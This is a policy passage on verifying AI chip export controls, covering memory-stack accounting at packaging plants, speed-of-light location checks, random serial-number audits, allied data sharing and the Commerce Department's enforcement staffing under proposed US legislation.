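Analysts who estimate accelerator production from Korean exports have to guess the price of HBM. A government could avoid this by asking the three main suppliers how many stacks they ship to each packaging plant. It could then compare deliveries with output:

unexplained stacks = delivered − used in accelerators − scrapped − added to stock

Suppose a plant receives 8 million memory stacks and reports making 900,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, which accounts for 7.2 million stacks. If it also scrapped 500,000 stacks and added 200,000 to its inventory, 100,000 are unexplained, enough for 12,500 accelerators.

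This check could reveal a large undeclared production run. It is less suited to finding small ones, because a 1 per cent error in the deliveries would amount to 80,000 stacks. It would also miss accelerators that a plant declared and a buyer later smuggled. Similar reports on logic dies would help, since they would link each die to its designer, as TSMC's records did in the Sophgo case.

Companies would resist reporting monthly deliveries, because the figures would reveal a great deal about the plans of Nvidia and its competitors. They would have to trust the US government with this information. The most useful figures would also have to come from South Korea and Taiwan, where it can't simply demand them.

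### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, one of the two AI chip bills that joined the MATCH Act in the defence bill, would require exporters to track their chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including location checks and on-site audits.

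A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make a chip look further away than it is. The check is cheap once the software exists, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's key. It also can't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it from Shanghai unnoticed.

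Audits can also be cheaper than they sound, because inspectors don't need to count everything. If they pick serial numbers at random:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 6 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, checking 50 serial numbers would reveal that some are missing about 95 per cent of the time. At Megaspeed, where about 37 per cent of the imported chips were unaccounted for, checking ten would have revealed this 99 per cent of the time. An inspector would then have to find out whether the missing chips were in China or in a warehouse.

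The calculation assumes that the operator can't prepare. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the March text allows "periodic" audits, which an operator could predict and hide evidence before. The solution is to make visits random or give very little notice, as nuclear inspectors do. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long.

### Sharing data among allies

One government often has only part of the information it needs. American officials know how many chips an exporter declared for Malaysia, while Malaysian officials can see whether they arrived and where they went next. If both kept serial numbers, they could find a diverted shipment even when their customs totals matched. Japan and the Netherlands could tell the United States when a Chinese factory failed to get an American part and tried to buy an equivalent from Japanese or Dutch suppliers.

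Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, already notify one another of some refused licences. But the group includes Russia and excludes Taiwan, so it is a poor place to exchange secrets about AI chips. A smaller group would work better. Sharing data would also be easier for the Dutch government to accept than the MATCH Act, since each country would still make its own decisions. If the allies drew the same conclusions from the data, the act's threats might also be less necessary.

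### Who would do the work

All of this would need people to read the reports and act on them. In 2025, Wolf counted two American officers abroad who dealt specifically with controls on China. If each inspected one site a week, together they would cover about 100 sites a year. The November 2026 rule has since added five countries, new reports from exporters and case-by-case decisions about data centres anywhere in the world.

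Other departments can help write rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Their involvement may reflect politics more than a staff shortage, and BIS still has to process the licences.

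The type of control also affects BIS's workload. Under a country-wide control with a policy of denial, BIS doesn't have to investigate which factory will use a machine, so the MATCH Act could save some work on each application. It would add work elsewhere, with a list of tools due after 60 days, a briefing after 90, regulations after 150 and a full report after 180. If Congress also requires exporters to track their chips, BIS will need engineers who can tell whether a location check is reliable and inspectors to visit the sites where it fails.
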